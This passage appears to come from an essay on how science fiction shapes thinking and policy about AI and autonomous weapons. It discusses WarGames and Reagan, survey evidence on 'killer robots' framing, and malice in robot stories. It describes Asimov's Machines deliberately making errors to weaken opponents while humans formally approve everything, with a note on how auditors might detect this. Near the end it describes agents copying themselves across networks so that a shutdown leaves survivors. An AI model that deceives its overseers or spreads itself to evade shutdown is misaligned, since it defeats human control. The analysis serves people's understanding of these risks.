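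Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, tells him that the Machines made the errors on purpose. They must not let humanity come to harm, and they have concluded that humanity would suffer without them, so they quietly weaken their opponents. If an executive disobeys a recommendation, the Machines treat the disobedience as new data and allow for it in the next one. People can still reject any single piece of advice, but they can't change the general direction. Calvin does not mind, because she thinks economic forces and wars controlled people's lives before, and the Machines will do better.

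People never regain command in this story, and it is unclear whether most of them would want to. Of these cases, this is the hardest to prevent with a rule requiring human approval, because a person formally approves everything. Bainbridge's operators were in a similar position, since they could check only whether a computer's decisions looked acceptable. An auditor might do better by examining many recommendations together, because 50 decisions that each lose a company a contract would look suspicious if they all hurt the same political movement, even if each one looked like an ordinary mistake.

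### Fiction's influence on opinion and policy

Campaigners against autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of frightening the public with images from films. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this claim and summarised their results for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and about which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen. Half of the sample answered the film questions first, to remind them of the stories.

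Calling the weapons "killer robots" did not make people more opposed to them, and the reminder had no significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed, and the reminder strengthened their opposition. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned films, and most gave moral or practical reasons for not letting machines decide whom to kill. An earlier survey by Carpenter also found that support for a campaign to ban the weapons did not depend on whether its name included "killer robots".

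This is good evidence that the label alone does not create the opposition, but weaker evidence that fiction has little influence. With about 500 people in each half, the survey could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points. The link with heavy viewing may also exist because people who already worry about technology choose such films. The experiment tested the effect of a phrase and a reminder, not a lifetime of stories. If nearly everyone has absorbed the idea of a murderous robot, there is no unaffected group to compare them with.

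Stories can also affect policy by reaching one powerful person. President Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on the weekend of its release in June 1983. A few days later, he described the plot at a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen (Kaplan, 2016). Vessey returned a week later and said, "the problem is much worse than you think." According to an extract from Kaplan's book on the Barnes & Noble website, the memos and studies that followed led to a directive on computer security, which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984. According to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018), members of Congress watched clips of the film at hearings on hacking and passed a law that later developed into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

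The president learned from the film about a risk that government experts already knew. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND and an adviser to the NSA, had warned in 1967 that computers on a network could not keep secrets, but the president had not heard this from him. The screenwriters consulted Ware about their plot. According to Kaplan's interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Ware told them that the real system was closed, but that some officer always wanted to work from home at weekends and left a way in.

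Reagan asked about hackers, and the directive and the law were about protecting computers from intruders. Neither dealt with the decision at the start of the film to remove people from the missile silos. Kaplan says that even the concern about hackers lapsed until the late 1990s, when the NSA's test and two real intrusions revived it.

### Malice and the convenient switch

Fiction writers can combine failures that a safety engineer might examine separately, such as a secure radio code, a mad general and a damaged receiver. They can also show why an organisation removed a safeguard, which a test of the finished machine does not reveal. Some armed forces use fiction for this purpose. Robinson and Bridgewater report that, at the conference where Hamilton spoke, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Brown of the US Air Force presented a series of short stories intended to make decision-makers think about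 AI, drones and teams of people and machines.

But writers choose events that make a good story, so how often an event appears in fiction is no evidence of how likely it is. A queue of confirmation requests left Waymo's cars standing in San Francisco, though it would make a poor story, as would a worker misreading a picture of a school bus.

Stories about machines that seize control are particularly misleading when they give the machines malice. Dennett kept a newspaper cutting from December 1981 headed "Robot killed repairman". At a Kawasaki factory in Japan, a malfunctioning robot arm had pushed a repairman against a machine that crushed him. He had entered the arm's workspace without following the instructions for shutting it down. Dennett thinks a Philadelphia newspaper reported this distant accident because readers could imagine that the robot had evil intentions. Anyone looking for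 such intentions would miss the practical remedy, which is a gate that cuts the power when someone opens it.

Hamilton's story probably benefited from the same habit of mind. Robinson and Bridgewater headed their account of it with a question about Skynet, the computer system that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. Project Ploughshares complains in *The 'Black Mirror' spectre and autonomous weapons* that people often use the *Terminator* scenario to dismiss important questions about the quality of human control over new weapons. For example, a minister can truthfully deny that a drone will rebel and still not explain how long its operator has to check a target.

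The endings also mislead because they rely on weaknesses that a real machine might not have. Kirk's argument works only because M-5 already accepts that murder is wrong, and WOPR stops because it cares about winning. Talking would not help with a machine whose goals gave it no reason to listen. HAL and the autopilot in *WALL-E* are each a single machine in one place, with parts that a person can disable by hand. The agents in RAND's exercise had copied themselves across networks worldwide. If there were 10,000 copies and a shutdown stopped 99.9 per cent of them, ten would still be running and could copy themselves again.
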